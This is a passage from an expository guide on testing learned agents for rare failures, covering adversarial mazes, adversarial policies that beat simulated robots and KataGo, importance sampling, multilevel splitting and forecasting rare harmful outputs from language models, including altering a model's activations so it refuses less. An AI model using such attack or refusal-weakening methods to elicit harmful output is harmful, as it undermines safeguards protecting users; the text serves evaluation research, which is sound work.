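Mazes that caused one agent to fail also caused others to fail, including agents with significantly different neural network architectures. This makes it less likely that the failures came from one unlucky training run, but it doesn't show what did cause them. The agents may have picked up the same bad habit from similar training mazes, or the mazes may be hard for everyone.

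Transfer of failures between agents affects both reliability and testing. Suppose an operator installs two agents, each of which fails in 1% of mazes, and switches to the second whenever the first fails. If their failures are independent, both fail in 1 maze out of 10,000. If they fail in the same mazes, both fail in 1 out of 100, and the second agent is useless as a backup. Transfer also reduces the compute needed for testing, because an evaluator can search with a small, fast agent and then try the worst mazes on a larger, slower one.

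### Failures that nobody could avoid

A low score doesn't always mean the agent did anything wrong. Everett and colleagues' racing agent earned its lowest rewards on tracks with sharp corners and a high reward on a short track without them. The agent earned reward for speed and lost 300 points for leaving the track. A perfect driver would also slow down for a sharp corner, so the low reward could reflect the track rather than the driving. To tell which, we would need to know how well another driver could do on the same track.

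An exact solver can measure how difficult a task is in small, fully known worlds. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) uses one to work out the difficulty of mazes with switches and gates. Three vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, solved only 6 of 150 episodes. Because the researchers could change one mechanism at a time while keeping the images, controls and scoring the same, they could trace the failures to specific causes, including long solutions and the need to work out what the switches did. They also suggest describing the same mazes in words, since a model that solves the written version but not the picture has a problem with perception rather than planning.

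For larger worlds, the evaluator can ask people to play the situations in which the agent failed, with the same view, controls and time limit as the agent. If people usually succeed, the failures were avoidable. But this doesn't show that people have a better worst case, because the evaluator chose only situations in which the agent failed. Suppose the agent and a person each always fail in 1% of mazes, but in different ones. Each would solve all the mazes in which the other fails, so testing both on only the agent's failures would favor the person even though their worst cases are equally bad.

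A fair comparison would require an equally thorough search for situations where people fail, which is hardly possible. An evaluator can run an unchanged copy of an agent millions of times, whereas a person gets tired, learns from each attempt and has to be paid. As a result, we know much more about the strange weaknesses of some learned agents than about those of the people we compare them with.

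An evaluator can also search for high regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's score. Suppose the score is the share of the time limit left when the agent reaches the goal, or 0 if it never gets there:

| Maze | Best achievable score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal sealed behind walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Very long route | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Short route through a nearly empty maze | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

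A search for the lowest score would find the sealed maze, or the maze with the very long route if the rules excluded sealed mazes. A search for the highest regret would find the nearly empty maze, where the agent wastes most of its time.

The best achievable score is usually unknown, so it has to be estimated. PAIRED, the regret-based method from Google Research, estimates it with a second agent. A program builds mazes that both agents attempt, and it is rewarded when the second agent does well and the first does badly. It gets no reward for a sealed maze because both agents fail. But if both agents also fail in the same solvable mazes, as the maze study suggests even quite different agents can, the estimated regret is close to zero in exactly the mazes the evaluator wants to find. Human players or an exact solver are a better reference where it is practical to use them.

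The search can be misled even when the best achievable score is known exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) gives the example of a T-maze, a corridor that splits into two arms with the goal at the end of one. The agent scores +1 for reaching the goal and −1 otherwise, but it can't see which arm is correct, so it has to guess and averages 0. Someone who knew the correct arm would score 1, so the regret is 1 even when the agent plays as well as it can.

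In an experiment with T-mazes and ordinary mazes, a training method that selected mazes by regret chose almost only T-mazes. The agent had nothing more to learn from them and did badly on ordinary mazes. A revised method, ReMiDi, stopped using T-mazes once new ones would look the same to the agent as those it had already met, and the agent it trained did better on ordinary mazes. Evaluators face the same problem when they measure regret against the shortest route, which no one new to the maze could know. They should instead compare the agent with the best result that a player with the same information could achieve.

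### Opponents that never stand up

In a competitive game, the opponent is part of the situation, so an evaluator can search over ways of playing against the agent. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) did this with simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies*. Most earlier attacks on learned agents added noise to what the agent observed. Gleave pointed out on AXRP (2020), a podcast on AI safety research, that anyone who can tamper with a robot's sensors has much easier ways of breaking it. In his team's experiments, the attacker could only move its own robot, like any other opponent.

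The agents under attack had trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps, playing against earlier versions of their opponents. The researchers froze each agent and trained a new opponent against it with ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding the opponent only for winning. They could see the agent's actions but not the inside of its neural network. The new opponents trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the agents they faced.

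In one game, *You Shall Not Pass*, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line behind a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86%. It fell to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position, and the runner failed to reach the line even though it could have gotten past.

To find out why, the researchers gave the runner a fixed, typical position for the blocker in place of the real one:

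| Blocker's win rate | Normal blocker | Adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Runner observes the blocker's position | 47% | 86% |
| Runner receives a fixed position instead | 78% | 1% |

Hiding the blocker made the runner worse against a normal opponent but nearly unbeatable against the adversarial one. This also answers the objection about unavoidable failures. The runner could physically have won, but it lost because of how its policy responded to the blocker's position.

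Blockers that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of games, so unusual behavior alone rarely made the runner fail. It took a search to find the particular positions that disrupted the runner, so a tester was unlikely to find them by trying a few odd opponents.

The search was less successful in a sumo game, where a robot loses if it falls over. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and one agent fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other agents, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary trained opponents won. Agents were also less vulnerable with four-legged bodies than with humanoid ones. The four-legged bodies have fewer moving parts, so an opponent has less control over what the agent observes.

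*Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (AIhub, 2020) recommends testing agents this way before safety-critical use. Such a test gives a lower bound on an agent's exploitability, which is how much better the best possible opponent would do against the agent than against a perfect player. If two perfect players would each win half the time, an opponent that wins 86% of its games against the agent shows that the agent's exploitability is at least 36 percentage points.

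### Beating superhuman Go programs

Those robots were not superhuman, so much stronger agents might not have such weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and in theory an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

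KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The program usually also searches through possible continuations, and it plays better the more of them it visits before each move. Without search, it plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best humans.

The researchers trained their adversary only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could learn which positions KataGo would misplay. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. The training required querying KataGo's network, but not reading its weights.

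They found two quite different attacks:

| Attack | KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | Original | No search | 99.9% |
| Cyclic | With a defence against the passing attack | No search | 100% |
| Cyclic | With a defence against the passing attack | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Cyclic | Original | 10 million | 72% |

The passing attack depends on the rules for ending the game. When both players pass, the computer rules award territory only where the other side has no stones. The adversary leaves a few weak stones in KataGo's large area and secures a small corner of its own. KataGo then passes too early, the adversary also passes, and KataGo gets no points for the large area. Human players usually agree to remove such hopeless stones before counting, so the attack seems to exploit the scoring rules more than a gap in KataGo's understanding of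 Go. It also works badly once KataGo searches. When KataGo used only eight visits per move, the adversary won 88% of games if it simulated KataGo's search exactly, and 15% if it used a prediction that needed less computation.

The cyclic attack exposes a real misjudgement. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the whole group. More search makes KataGo less likely to lose, but it still loses most of these games at 10 million visits.

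Despite these wins, the adversaries are poor Go players. They lose to amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. The researchers deliberately looked for this kind of circular result, because an adversary that was simply better at Go would not have shown a particular flaw in KataGo. The amateurs' wins also show that a human player can handle the situations in which KataGo fails.

The adversary that exploited the ring-shaped groups also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts then learned the method and, without computer help, consistently beat several superhuman programs. Wang and colleagues also report that another team, using a similar approach, beat a copy of the Go program AlphaZero in 90% of games without search and 65% with 800 visits per move. KataGo's weakness is therefore unlikely to be just a quirk of its training.

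Training the cyclic adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and training the passing adversary took 0.13%. For most agents, even a small fraction of the computing power used in training would allow far more testing than evaluators usually do.

### Searching again after retraining

Once a search has found a failure, the agent can be trained on it. Gleave and colleagues did this with their robots, and the retrained agents could withstand the adversary they had trained against. But when the researchers repeated the search against a retrained agent, they found a new adversary that beat it by physically getting in its way. This is closer to how a normal opponent would play than the first adversary's method was, and the researchers suggest that more rounds of training might protect against a wider range of attacks.

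Fixing the passing attack on KataGo led to a similar result. Wang and colleagues added a rule, without retraining the program, that stopped it from passing while the outcome could still change. The rule blocked the attack completely and weakened KataGo only slightly, with the defended version winning 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search. The researchers found the more serious cyclic attack only by searching for attacks again, this time against the defended version.

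KataGo's developer later added positions from known attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes another attack, made by training an earlier adversary further. This adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. It again won by capturing a ring-shaped group, though a larger and more oblong one than before. The researchers also tried two other defenses, repeated rounds of attack and retraining and a different kind of neural network, but newly trained adversaries beat both.

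The 56% win rate was lower than the earlier attack achieved against versions without this training, so the retraining helped, and it may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But it did not teach KataGo to judge ring-shaped groups correctly in general, even though the developer knew exactly what kind of mistake to fix.

An evaluator can check whether a maze agent has learned a general skill or memorised particular layouts by holding back some of the failures. Suppose a search finds 40 mazes that the agent fails. The developer trains the agent on 30 of them, and the evaluator keeps the other 10 secret. If the agent then solves the 30 but not the 10, it has probably memorised particular layouts. If it solves all 40, it has learned something about mazes like these, but a fresh search might still find another kind that it fails. The evaluator should also repeat the original random test,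 because training on unusual mazes can make the agent worse at common ones.

Some developers build the search into training, so that the agent faces a new adversary as it improves. *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on walking robots, warns that an adversary trained in the usual way doesn't necessarily keep getting better. The robot then learns to resist a weak adversary but remains vulnerable to a strong one. The paper's method rewards the adversary for causing safety failures, instead of giving it the opposite of the robot's reward. Whatever the method, the final search should use an adversary the agent has never faced, or the evaluator will only measure how well the agent has adapted to the adversary it trained against.

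Developers can also change the training situations without an opponent. In a game where several agents gathered resources, Everett and colleagues searched for layouts that would lead to less conflict and more equal shares. Training on those layouts changed the agents' behaviour.

### A search result is not a probability

Finding a failure shows that it can happen, but not how often. Suppose a maze generator makes 25 independent choices between placing a wall and leaving a gap, each with equal probability. There are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible mazes. If the search finds one maze in which the agent always fails, that maze adds only about 1 in 34 million to the overall failure probability, so it barely changes the agent's average.

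Finding many mazes in which the agent fails doesn't show how often it fails. A hundred such mazes might be slight variations on a single layout, since the search works by making small changes. Even if they were all distinct, they would make up only about 1 in 340,000 of this test distribution. Conversely, a single maze found by the search could belong to a family of a million that all trigger the same fault, in which case the agent would fail about 3% of the time. To estimate the failure rate, the evaluator needs to know how often the generator produces the feature that causes the failure.

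The share of search episodes that end in failure does not measure how often the agent would normally fail, because the search is designed to maximize that share. Finding 2,000 failures in 5,000 episodes would show that the search works, but not that the agent normally fails 40% of the time. Some methods can recover the true probability from targeted tests by accounting for how much more often they test each situation than it would normally occur. One of them trains a separate model to predict where the agent will fail.

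How much a rare failure matters also depends on who chooses the situations. Nobody designs office buildings to confuse a delivery robot, so a layout that occurs in one building in a million may never cause trouble. But a Go program's opponents are trying to beat it. Before anyone knew about ring-shaped groups, KataGo could play many games without losing to one. When the attack became public, the test distribution changed even though KataGo had not, because anyone who learned the method could set up the same situation in every game.

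The case for worst-case testing is strongest for agents that people have a reason to attack, such as those that handle payments or private files. For a robot in an ordinary building, searching for failures mainly helps developers find faults they can fix. Those failures can't count against a claim of human parity until someone estimates how often they occur.

### Hand-written edge cases

A tester can also write down situations that might cause the agent trouble. Knott and colleagues (2021) took this idea from unit testing, in which programmers check small pieces of code against cases with a known correct result. They wrote such tests for agents that play the cooking game *Overcooked* with a partner, covering unusual situations and unusual partner behaviour. The tests revealed differences between the agents that their average scores generally did not.

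For a maze agent, a short list of edge cases might look like this:

| Situation | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The goal is directly behind the starting point | Turn around within a few seconds |
| The room is empty apart from the goal | Walk to the goal without circling the walls |
| Two rooms look identical | Leave the wrong one and try the other |
| A familiar route is suddenly blocked | Stop pushing against the obstacle and look for another way |

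Running 20 hand-built cases 20 times each takes 400 episodes, compared with 5,000 for one small search. The tester can make sure in advance that each case is solvable, and people can play the same cases in about an hour. Failures are easy to interpret because each case tests one skill. The tester can rerun the cases after every update, together with any failures that earlier searches found.

The limitation of designing tests by hand is that the tester has to think of the problem. Gleave and colleagues noted that their adversaries don't look like difficult opponents to a human observer. Few testers would have checked whether a humanoid robot could run past someone lying on the floor, and it took an automated search to discover KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups. Once the cyclic attack is known, though, a tester can set up such groups by hand, which takes much less compute than training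 an adversary.

A fixed list of tests also becomes less informative over time, because developers who see the tests can train on them, deliberately or not. The agent may then pass them without having the skills they were meant to measure. Small variations help testers detect this. If the agent turns around for a goal directly behind it, the tester can move the goal a little to the left, or lengthen the corridor, and check whether the agent still turns around.

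### When the search finds nothing

The lowest expected score that a search finds cannot be below the true worst case, W(A), but it may be far above it, because a better search might find a much worse situation in the same set. Kohli and colleagues note that many image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures, seemed robust against weak attacks but got essentially every image wrong under stronger ones.

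An unsuccessful search doesn't support the 3/n bound either, because the bound applies to situations drawn at random from the test distribution and the search moves away from them. Suppose an evaluator starts from 300 random mazes and spends another 50,000 episodes on altered copies, all without a failure. Only the first attempt in each of the 300 random mazes counts towards the bound, so the evaluator can rule out failure probabilities above about 1 in 100. The other 50,000 episodes may well be better evidence of safety, but there is no simple formula for how much better.

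An evaluator can test the search on an agent with a known fault. For example, they can alter a copy of the maze agent so that it freezes whenever it sees two doors side by side, then ask a colleague who doesn't know about the change to run the search. If a search of the real agent finds no faults, that is stronger evidence that it has none when the colleague found eight out of ten planted faults than when they found one. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so this test doesn't give the probability that the search missed a natural fault.

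Formal verification can sometimes prove that a failure is impossible. The researcher calculates limits on the neural network's possible outputs for a whole range of inputs, instead of trying inputs one at a time. If even the worst output within those limits is acceptable, no input in the range can cause a failure. The limits are usually wider than the network's real range of outputs, so the method may fail to prove that a safe network is safe. Kohli and colleagues had some success with this on image classifiers, but the methods did not scale easily to large networks. An agent in a maze is even harder to verify, because each action changes what it observes next, so the possible outputs at one step widen the range of inputs at the next.

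For most learned agents, a search that finds no failures is only as convincing as the effort put into it. The evaluator should report which situations the search allowed, how it changed them, how many starting points and episodes it used, and which faults it caught in trials. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the evaluator spent an afternoon moving walls or trained an adversary with a seventh of the compute used to train KataGo.

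## Estimating the probability of failure from targeted tests

Importance sampling has the efficiency of a targeted search but still estimates the failure rate that random testing would measure. The evaluator tests dangerous situations more often than they normally occur, then gives each failure there less weight to correct for the extra tests.

### Counting a failure as a fiftieth

Suppose 1% of the mazes in a test distribution are hard. The agent fails in 1 attempt out of 100 at a hard maze, and in 1 out of a million at any other maze. Its overall failure probability is

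p = 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000101,

or about 1 in 9,900. The evaluator doesn't know these failure rates, but can recognise a hard maze and knows how often the generator produces one.

An ordinary test of 10,000 episodes would contain about 100 hard mazes and one failure, which is too few to estimate the failure rate reliably. If the evaluator makes half of the mazes hard instead, the agent will fail in about 50 of the 5,000 hard ones. Hard mazes are now 50 times as common as in the ordinary test, so each of those failures counts as a fiftieth of a failure. The 50 failures therefore add up to one failure in 10,000 episodes, which is very close to the true rate.

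In general, let P(x) be the probability of situation x under the test distribution and Q(x) its probability in the targeted test. The importance weight of x is

w(x) = P(x)/Q(x),

and the estimate of p is the sum of the weights of all the episodes that ended in failure, divided by the total number of episodes. The estimate is right on average for any choice of Q, provided that Q gives some chance to every situation in which the agent can fail. The choice of Q affects only how much the estimate varies from one test to the next.

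The evaluator can also reuse the same episodes for a different test distribution. If another building has twice as many hard mazes, each failure in a hard maze counts as a twenty-fifth instead of a fiftieth. This works only for differences that the evaluator knows about and can quantify.

### Why the square root

Uesato and colleagues proved that the estimate varies least when the evaluator tests each situation in proportion to P(x) × √f(x), where f(x) is the agent's chance of failing there. The square root appears because an episode's result is either 1 or 0, so its standard deviation is about √f(x) when f(x) is small. It makes sense to run more tests where results vary more.

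For the example, the calculation goes like this:

| | Hard mazes | Other mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the test distribution | 1% | 99% |
| Chance of failure, f | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| √f | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Share × √f | 0.00100 | 0.00099 |
| Share of the targeted test | 50.3% | 49.7% |
| Weight of one failure | 0.0199 | 1.99 |

Splitting the test in half was therefore almost ideal. To see how much it saves, we can ask how many episodes bring the standard error down to 10% of p. For an ordinary test, the relative standard error is √((1 − p)/(np)), so the answer is about 990,000. For the ideal targeted test it is

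√((m²/p² − 1)/n),

where m is the average of √f over the test distribution, here 0.00199. The answer is about 39,000 episodes, or 25 times fewer.

Half of those episodes test mazes where the agent almost never fails, but the evaluator can't know that these mazes are safe without testing them. An evaluator who tested only hard mazes could measure the failure rate there to within 10% in 9,900 episodes. The resulting estimate of p would be just 1% too low, but only because the other mazes are safe.

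Testing in proportion to f itself, rather than its square root, puts too many of the episodes, about 99%, in hard mazes. A failure in any other maze then counts as 101 failures. Such failures are very rare, but they count so heavily that the added variance makes the theoretical standard error exactly the same as for ordinary testing.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict f(x) from the starting situation, because real mazes aren't labelled as hard or easy. The finished agent failed too rarely for them to train the network on its failures. The typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so it would have fallen only two or three times in as many episodes as its entire training took.

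Earlier versions of the same agent had fallen much more often, and the researchers already had the records from training. For each training episode, the network received the starting situation, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise was added to the agent's actions. It learned to predict whether the episode ended in failure. The researchers left out the beginning of training, when the agent failed all the time.

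The method assumes that the finished agent fails in the same kinds of situation as its predecessors, only less often. If an earlier version fails 100 times as often in the same places, the same number of episodes gives the network 100 times as many failures to learn from. The predictions need only be correct relative to one another. If every prediction were ten times too high, their square roots would all be too high by the same factor, and the evaluator would test the same mazes.

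To draw situations with the right frequencies, the evaluator generates an ordinary maze, runs the agent in it with probability equal to the square root of the predicted failure probability, and otherwise discards it. In the example, the evaluator generates about 500 mazes for every one the agent attempts. This is worthwhile if generating a maze takes a fraction of a second and running the agent takes minutes, or needs a real robot and someone to watch it.

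Uesato and colleagues also let the evaluator replace the square root with another power. A lower power spreads the tests more evenly, so it suits a predictor that underestimates failure probabilities, while a higher power suits one that overestimates them.

### Results for the car and the humanoid

The researchers used the predictor both to find failures and to estimate how often they occur. To find a failure, they drew 1,000 racetracks or 10,000 starting poses, ran the agent only on the track or pose with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this with new draws until the agent failed.

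| Episodes needed | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| First failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Estimate within a factor of three, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimate within a factor of three, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents. The last two rows show how many episodes were needed for the estimate to fall between a third and three times the true probability in 95% of tests.

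The predictor reduces testing time by less than it reduces the number of episodes, because it takes time to train and run. Random testing took 77 hours on average to find a fall. Testing with the predictor took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes of training, which is about 61 times faster overall. The researchers also tried rerunning the starting situations that had caused failures during training, which needs no predictor. For the humanoid, this found a failure after a median of 10,000 episodes. For one of the agents it found none, because the agent had learned to handle all of those poses while still failing in other situations.

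The predictor reduced the number of episodes needed to find the humanoid's first fall by a factor of about 3,000, but it reduced the number needed to estimate the failure probability p by a factor of only 34. A search can stop at the first failure of any kind, while an estimate has to cover every kind of failure that makes up a large part of p.

The researchers confirmed that the estimates were accurate by also measuring p directly, with 5 million ordinary episodes for the car and 20 million for the humanoid. This is strong evidence that the predictor missed no major type of failure in these two cases. But an evaluator who could run that many ordinary episodes wouldn't need the method, so most users won't be able to check their estimates this way.

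Uesato and colleagues then used the estimates to choose the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents, saved at evenly spaced points in training. With random testing, 36 of the 50 never fell, so the evaluator could only pick one of the 36 at random. If the 500,000 or so episodes were shared equally, each agent completed about 10,000, and by the 3/n rule, that many episodes without a fall can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 4,000. Using the predictor, they soon found the weak agents, and the agent they chose was more than three times as reliable as the choice from random testing.

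Choosing the last agent would not have worked as well, since reliability went up and down over the course of training.

### Failures that the predictor misses

Importance sampling is most dangerous when the predictor rates a case as safe but the agent fails on it. Suppose the maze generator produces a glass wall in 1 maze out of 10,000, and the agent always fails there. Earlier versions of the agent never encountered one, and the predictor gives these mazes a failure probability of 1 in 100 million. The glass-wall mazes add 0.0001 to the agent's overall failure probability, which doubles it to about 0.000201.

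In the ideal test of 39,000 episodes, the evaluator would expect to run only 0.2 mazes with a glass wall and would have an 82% chance of running none. If none are run, the estimate would be about 0.0001, half the true value. The evaluator would see no sign of this error in the results, which would include about 196 failures, all in hard mazes, and give a standard error of about 7%. An ordinary test of the same length would have only a 2% chance of missing the glass walls.

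If the targeted test does include such an episode and the agent fails in it, the failure has a weight of about 20. It raises the estimate to 0.0006, three times the true value, and accounts for more than 80% of it. Discarding the episode as an outlier would remove the most informative one in the test. The estimate is correct on average because a few large overestimates balance many moderate underestimates, but an evaluator who runs the test only once can't rely on that balance.

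*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on language models, calls this problem under-coverage. It points out that an estimate can collapse even when the targeted test produces many more failures than ordinary testing would, so finding many failures does not prove that the estimate is sound.

Several precautions reduce the risk:

- Draw part of the test from the ordinary distribution. If half of the 39,000 episodes are ordinary ones and the weights take this into account, no weight can exceed 2, and the chance of missing the glass walls falls from 82% to 13%.
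- Run a separate ordinary test alongside the targeted one, and use its result if it finds at least several failures. Uesato and colleagues suggest this because it never costs more than about twice as much as ordinary testing.
- Use a predictor that gives higher failure probabilities for unfamiliar situations. The humanoid predictor compared each starting pose with the 32 most similar poses in the training records, and its prediction rose when none of them were close.
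- Report the largest weights and how much of the estimate comes from the single most heavily weighted failure.

None of these precautions would catch a failure that occurs once in 10 million episodes and that the predictor rates as safe. Ordinary testing would also miss it, but the targeted test can look much better in this respect because its standard error is small.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

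Multilevel splitting needs no predictor. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) explains how it breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose an agent fails if it takes more than 60 seconds to finish a maze. The evaluator runs it in random mazes and keeps the slowest 10%, perhaps those that took over 25 seconds. The evaluator then makes slightly altered copies of these, discards any that take less than 25 seconds, and again keeps the slowest 10%, perhaps those over 40 seconds. If two more rounds raise the cutoff to 60 seconds, the estimated failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. With 3,600 independent mazes at each level, the relative standard error would be about 10% after 14,400 episodes, whereas ordinary testing would need about a million episodes for the same precision. Real tests need more than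 14,400 because an altered copy isn't independent of the original until the evaluator has changed it many times, and the changes have to preserve the relative frequencies of mazes in the test distribution.

The method depends on a score that gets steadily worse as failure approaches. If the agent solves nearly every maze in 15 seconds and freezes in a few, the slow mazes don't help find the ones where it freezes. Uesato and colleagues didn't compare their predictor with such methods, on the grounds that their failure signal was binary. That reason seems weak for the humanoid, which failed when its head dropped below a fixed height. The lowest height its head reached would have been a natural score, and the comparison would have been useful.

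Splitting also works within an episode. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, periodically shift their testing budget towards half-written answers that seem likely to end in the target failure. They judge this from the model's internal activity and sample every continuation from the original model, so they don't have to train anything. An evaluator could do the same with a simulated maze by copying the simulation when the agent starts walking in circles.

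### Making traffic more dangerous

For a self-driving car, most of the danger comes from what other drivers do after the test begins, so choosing the starting situation isn't enough. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the surrounding vehicles to challenge the car under test. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for testing such cars, they removed the long stretches of uneventful driving from the training data and kept moments that demand action, such as another driver running a red light. They tested a real automated car on highway and urban tracks, with simulated traffic around it, and reported that their method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

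The weights work as they do for mazes, except that they multiply. If a driver would normally cut in at a given moment once in 1,000 times and the simulation makes it happen half the time, a resulting crash counts as 0.002. If the crash also required a second driver to brake, and the simulation made that ten times as likely as normal, it counts as 0.0002. Changing the behaviour of every vehicle at every moment would multiply thousands of weights together and make the estimate useless, so it is better to intervene only at critical moments. The estimate also depends on knowing how people normally drive. If drivers run red lights twice as often as the simulation assumes, crashes caused by running them will count for half as much as they should.

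### Rare answers from language models

Computer-using agents are built on language models, whose answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. A fixed prompt therefore has its own probability of failure, as a particular maze does. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on this measure, went from 0.3% to 18%.

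Generating 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues instead made a less safe version of each model by altering its internal activity so that it refused less often. They sampled answers from this altered version and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A language model assigns a probability to every word it writes, so an evaluator with full access to both versions can calculate these weights exactly.

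To keep the two versions from differing too much, the researchers could blend their probabilities, or let the unsafe version write the beginning of an answer and the original write the rest. They used a tenth of the requests to pick the settings that gave the most stable estimates. The results agreed with those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers could be enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

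Some of the estimates are much smaller than that and deserve less trust. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. A rewording with the same meaning raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. The second estimate is easy to check by sampling, but the first is impossible to check that way, and under-coverage produces estimates that are far too low. The comparison with brute force also left out every request for which 10,000 ordinary answers contained no harmful one, so it supports the method only for probabilities of roughly 1 in 10,000 and above.

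Angell and colleagues tested only single answers to single prompts. For an agent that takes many steps, the evaluator would have to multiply the weights of all the steps, as in the traffic simulation, and also simulate how the user or the computer responds. The researchers give a formula for this but haven't tried it. They also used a language model to judge which answers were harmful, so the estimate includes the judge's mistakes. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000, most of the measured rate comes from those wrong flags.

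### Forecasting failures that haven't occurred

The methods so far estimate the probability of failures that appear in the test, sometimes only because the test is designed to provoke them. Researchers have also tried to predict failures that don't appear, using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict, for example, the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used tests of 1,000 prompts or fewer to forecast how a model would behave on the worst of 100,000 prompts.

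They first measure f(x), the probability that the model misbehaves, for each prompt in the test. They convert each value to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln f),

and take the ten highest. If the tail of the distribution has a common shape known as a Gumbel tail, then these scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. Extending the line gives a forecast for rarer prompts.

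The rule is easier to see with powers of ten. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third, and the straight line means that it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Failure probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% (measured) |
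| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% (forecast) |

A small change in the data can change the forecast substantially. If the worst prompt in 1,000 had an exponent of 4.5, the last forecast would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%. Using ten points instead of two makes the line more stable, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are still sensitive to which prompts are in the test.

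Prompts that are each very unlikely to cause a failure can together make one likely. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast this combined risk as well as the risk from the worst prompt. They also forecast the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

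The main experiment used generated prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 prompts, based on a test of 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

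This accuracy is good enough to warn a developer that a problem is likely to appear after release, but not to certify that a system meets a limit such as 1 failure in a million. Most of the forecasts were for the probability that the model would write one specific sentence or keyword, because calculating that takes little computation. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the researchers predicted correctly in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time.

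The forecasts assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as prompts in the test, and Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the distributions differ. Users trying to break a model will change their prompts once they learn what works. The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, so applying the method to billions of prompts would mean extrapolating well beyond the range anyone has checked.

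Angell and colleagues combined their own estimates with a similar forecast. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of the harmful requests and used 30% to predict the riskiest prompts among the other 70%. The predictions were close. But each request had 25 rewordings, so the first group probably contained other versions of most requests in the second. The second group was also little more than twice as large as the first, which made this much easier than predicting the effects of a large release.

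This kind of forecast may not work for a maze agent. The method relies on most prompts having some small chance of producing a bad answer, with the chance rising gradually towards the worst prompts. If an agent always solves most mazes and always fails in a few, a test that includes none of those few gives a failure probability of zero for every maze, so there is no trend to extrapolate. The evaluator could use the time taken instead of the failure probability, but would then face the same difficulty that multilevel splitting has with an agent that fails without warning.

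### Estimating without finding an example

Importance sampling gives an estimate of zero unless it finds at least one failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied whether an evaluator can estimate the probability of failure without finding one, a problem they called low-probability estimation. They worked at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI safety theory.

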